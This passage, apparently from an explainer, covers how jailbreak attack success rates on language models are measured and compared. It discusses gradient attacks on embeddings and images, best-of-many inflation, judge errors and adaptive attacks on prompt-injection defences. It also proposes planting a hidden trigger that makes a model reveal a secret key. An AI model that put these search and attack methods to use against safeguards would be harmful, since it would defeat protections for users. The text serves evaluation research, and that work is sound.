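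Another method applies PGD directly to the embeddings without converting them back to text. The attack can again have a norm budget, but the altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Schwinn and colleagues describe such attacks as mostly a development tool. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites one case in which a modified embedding attack overturned a defence's original evaluation.

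A PGD attack that succeeds in embedding space doesn't show that any text would succeed. Every text is a sequence of embeddings, so if no embeddings in a region work, no text in that region works either. But a failed PGD search can't establish that no embeddings work.

### Pictures as inputs

Vision-language models accept pictures along with text, and ordinary PGD works on the pictures. The attacker can use the same sign steps, L-infinity budget and clipping as for a classifier, but the loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce chosen text. Saving the altered picture rounds each value by at most 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is small compared with a budget of 8. The attack therefore avoids the difficult conversion from mixtures to text. *Revisiting JBShield* also cites work by Carlini and others showing that safety-trained models are vulnerable to attacks on continuous inputs.

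If the same model has a low ASR for text and a high one for pictures, the gap may partly reflect how much easier it is to search over pixels. The pixel budget makes sense if the altered picture has to look harmless to someone else, but an attacker who uploads their own picture can change it as much as they like.

For both kinds of input, the usual loss doesn't show whether the attack has succeeded, unlike the CW loss for classifiers. Most text attacks raise the probability of a fixed opening that signals agreement, but the model may produce that opening and then refuse, or comply without using it. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can look more robust than it is if its usual wording differs from the fixed opening.

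### What the rate is supposed to estimate

*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, found no clear and specific way of measuring ASR across studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft ask when two of these rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which depends on three things:

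- the criteria that define a successful attack;
- the distribution of harmful requests that the test set is meant to represent;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources.

Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard one, which would be unfair however many patients it included. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

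### One attempt or the best of many

In their examples, coherence most often fails because attempts are counted differently. The formula for independent restarts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, applies here too. If each attempt succeeds with probability 5%, the success rate for the same model and attack is 5% with one attempt and about 64% with the best of 20.

The single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate the best-of-20 rate, because requests differ in difficulty. All three of these invented test sets have an average success rate of 5% per attempt:

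| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 64% |
| 10% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 44% |
| 100% on one request in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison of this kind in a paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one called GCG. For each request, the new method sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings for choosing tokens, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. GCG got one answer per request, using the prompt it reached after 500 search steps. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A fairer comparison would also test 392 of the prompts GCG produced during its search.

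They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 answers per request under each setting. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At higher temperatures, success became less likely on many requests, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which repeated attempts turn into successes.

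In another comparison, Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts each but tried the unaltered requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each unaltered request from one of the same models, the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak had a reported rate of 88%, and most others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage came from extra attempts. A new method that gets K attempts should therefore have to beat K attempts with the unaltered request.

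If one PGD restart succeeds against an ordinary classifier, the classifier isn't robust on that test sample. Repeated attempts on a language model can't be judged the same way, because a model that picks tokens at random gives nearly every possible answer some probability. With unlimited attempts, almost any such model would eventually give a harmful answer, and a worst case over all attempts couldn't distinguish between models. The threat model therefore has to include the number of attempts.

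Many studies avoid this randomness by always picking the most probable token. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots usually sample tokens at random, and that a model that looks safe under the fixed rule can still give harmful answers in a significant share of random samples.

ASRs can also differ in whether the attacker may use a different jailbreak for each request or must use the same one for all of them. Papers have used the term "Top-1" for both. Another difference is whether researchers tuned the jailbreak on the test requests or on separate ones.

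Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing ASR across topics. A higher ASR for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder.

### Requests that are not harmful

The measurement can be invalid even if both tests count attempts in the same way. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering many of these requests would not break the usage policies the requests were based on. Of the ten about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something.

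Image tests have a similar problem when people also misread the altered pictures, but in text tests the expected answer can be wrong before the attack starts.

### Errors by the judge

A program can check a classifier's label exactly. Deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement, and most studies leave this to another language model, called the judge. Let α be the true success rate, h the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is:

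ASR = hα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right on 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has h = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first model, and h = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge has the same overall accuracy on both models.

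If h and f are known, solving the formula for α gives (ASR − f)/(h − f), which is 50% for both models. To estimate h and f, people must label answers for each model and attack. The correction also magnifies sampling error because it divides by h − f, which is 0.6 here. If the judge is barely better than guessing, h − f is close to zero and the correction is useless.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of false alarms on the measured success rate. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each refusal for a harmful answer. The measured best-of-20 rate is then about 64%, as in the earlier example, although the true rate is zero.

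Differences between judges have affected published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that tested two Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% and 40%, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the models' order. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% between models.

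*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that one judge flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, even though partial compliance counted as harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced subset of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing.

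Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge passed, which included most of the obvious refusals. The other judges therefore faced an unusually hard selection, and being right on half of it doesn't mean they would do as badly on all answers. But false alarms among flagged answers still inflate an ASR. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest.

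That correction is rough. It doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed, and it can be too severe if the judge flagged several answers to the same request. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Combining judges helped less because they often made the same errors.

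The researchers also built a test set from the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This reduces judging errors, but the selected requests, like a selection of robust pictures, may not represent the rest.

### Small test sets and overlooked settings

Public test sets for jailbreaks typically contain 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. This margin of 8.3 points on either side is about eight times as wide as the margin for 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at the same success rate. They concede that small sets need much less computation and are enough to detect large effects.

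Software settings also affect the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model while changing settings such as the formatting around the conversation, the filter on allowed tokens and the numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% among the versions with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and was 47% without one. A paper could reasonably have used any of these versions.

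### Lessons that transfer

Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, are just as necessary for testing language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attacks bypassed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

Adaptive attacks are sometimes weaker than ordinary ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested three attacks on eight defences, and the adaptive version did worse than the ordinary one in eight of the 24 pairings. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so evaluators should run both and take the worst case for each request. They also have to keep the number of attempts the same when comparing defences, or the combined attack gains an advantage just from trying more often.

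Reports still need to include performance without an attack, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, like the classifier that always answers "frog". The counterpart of clean accuracy is how often the model answers harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues found that few defence papers measured this properly. Paired tests are still useful for comparing two models on the same requests, as long as the judge's errors don't differ between the models.

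Some of the sanity checks, such as expecting an unlimited attack to succeed every time, don't carry over to language models. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that automated text attacks often had success rates well below 100% even on undefended models, and did worse than people writing jailbreaks by hand. A low success rate on a defended model may therefore mean only that the attack is weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a thorough test should include human attackers, but such a test is harder to repeat.

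Certificates can't currently fill this gap. Schwinn and colleagues expect the distance between proved bounds and attack results to be even wider for language models, because the models are larger and the space of possible texts is complex. White-box testing is also often impossible. Outside testers of a proprietary model may not know whether a lower ASR came from better training or a new filter, and the version they tested may later become unavailable.

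*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Schwinn and colleagues propose making some of them simpler again. For example, researchers could train a model to reveal a harmless secret key only when its input contains a hidden trigger. A program can check whether the key appears, and because the researchers chose the trigger, they know that a failed attack has missed an input that works. This tests how well an attack searches, but Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on simplified tasks could create a false sense of security about real systems.
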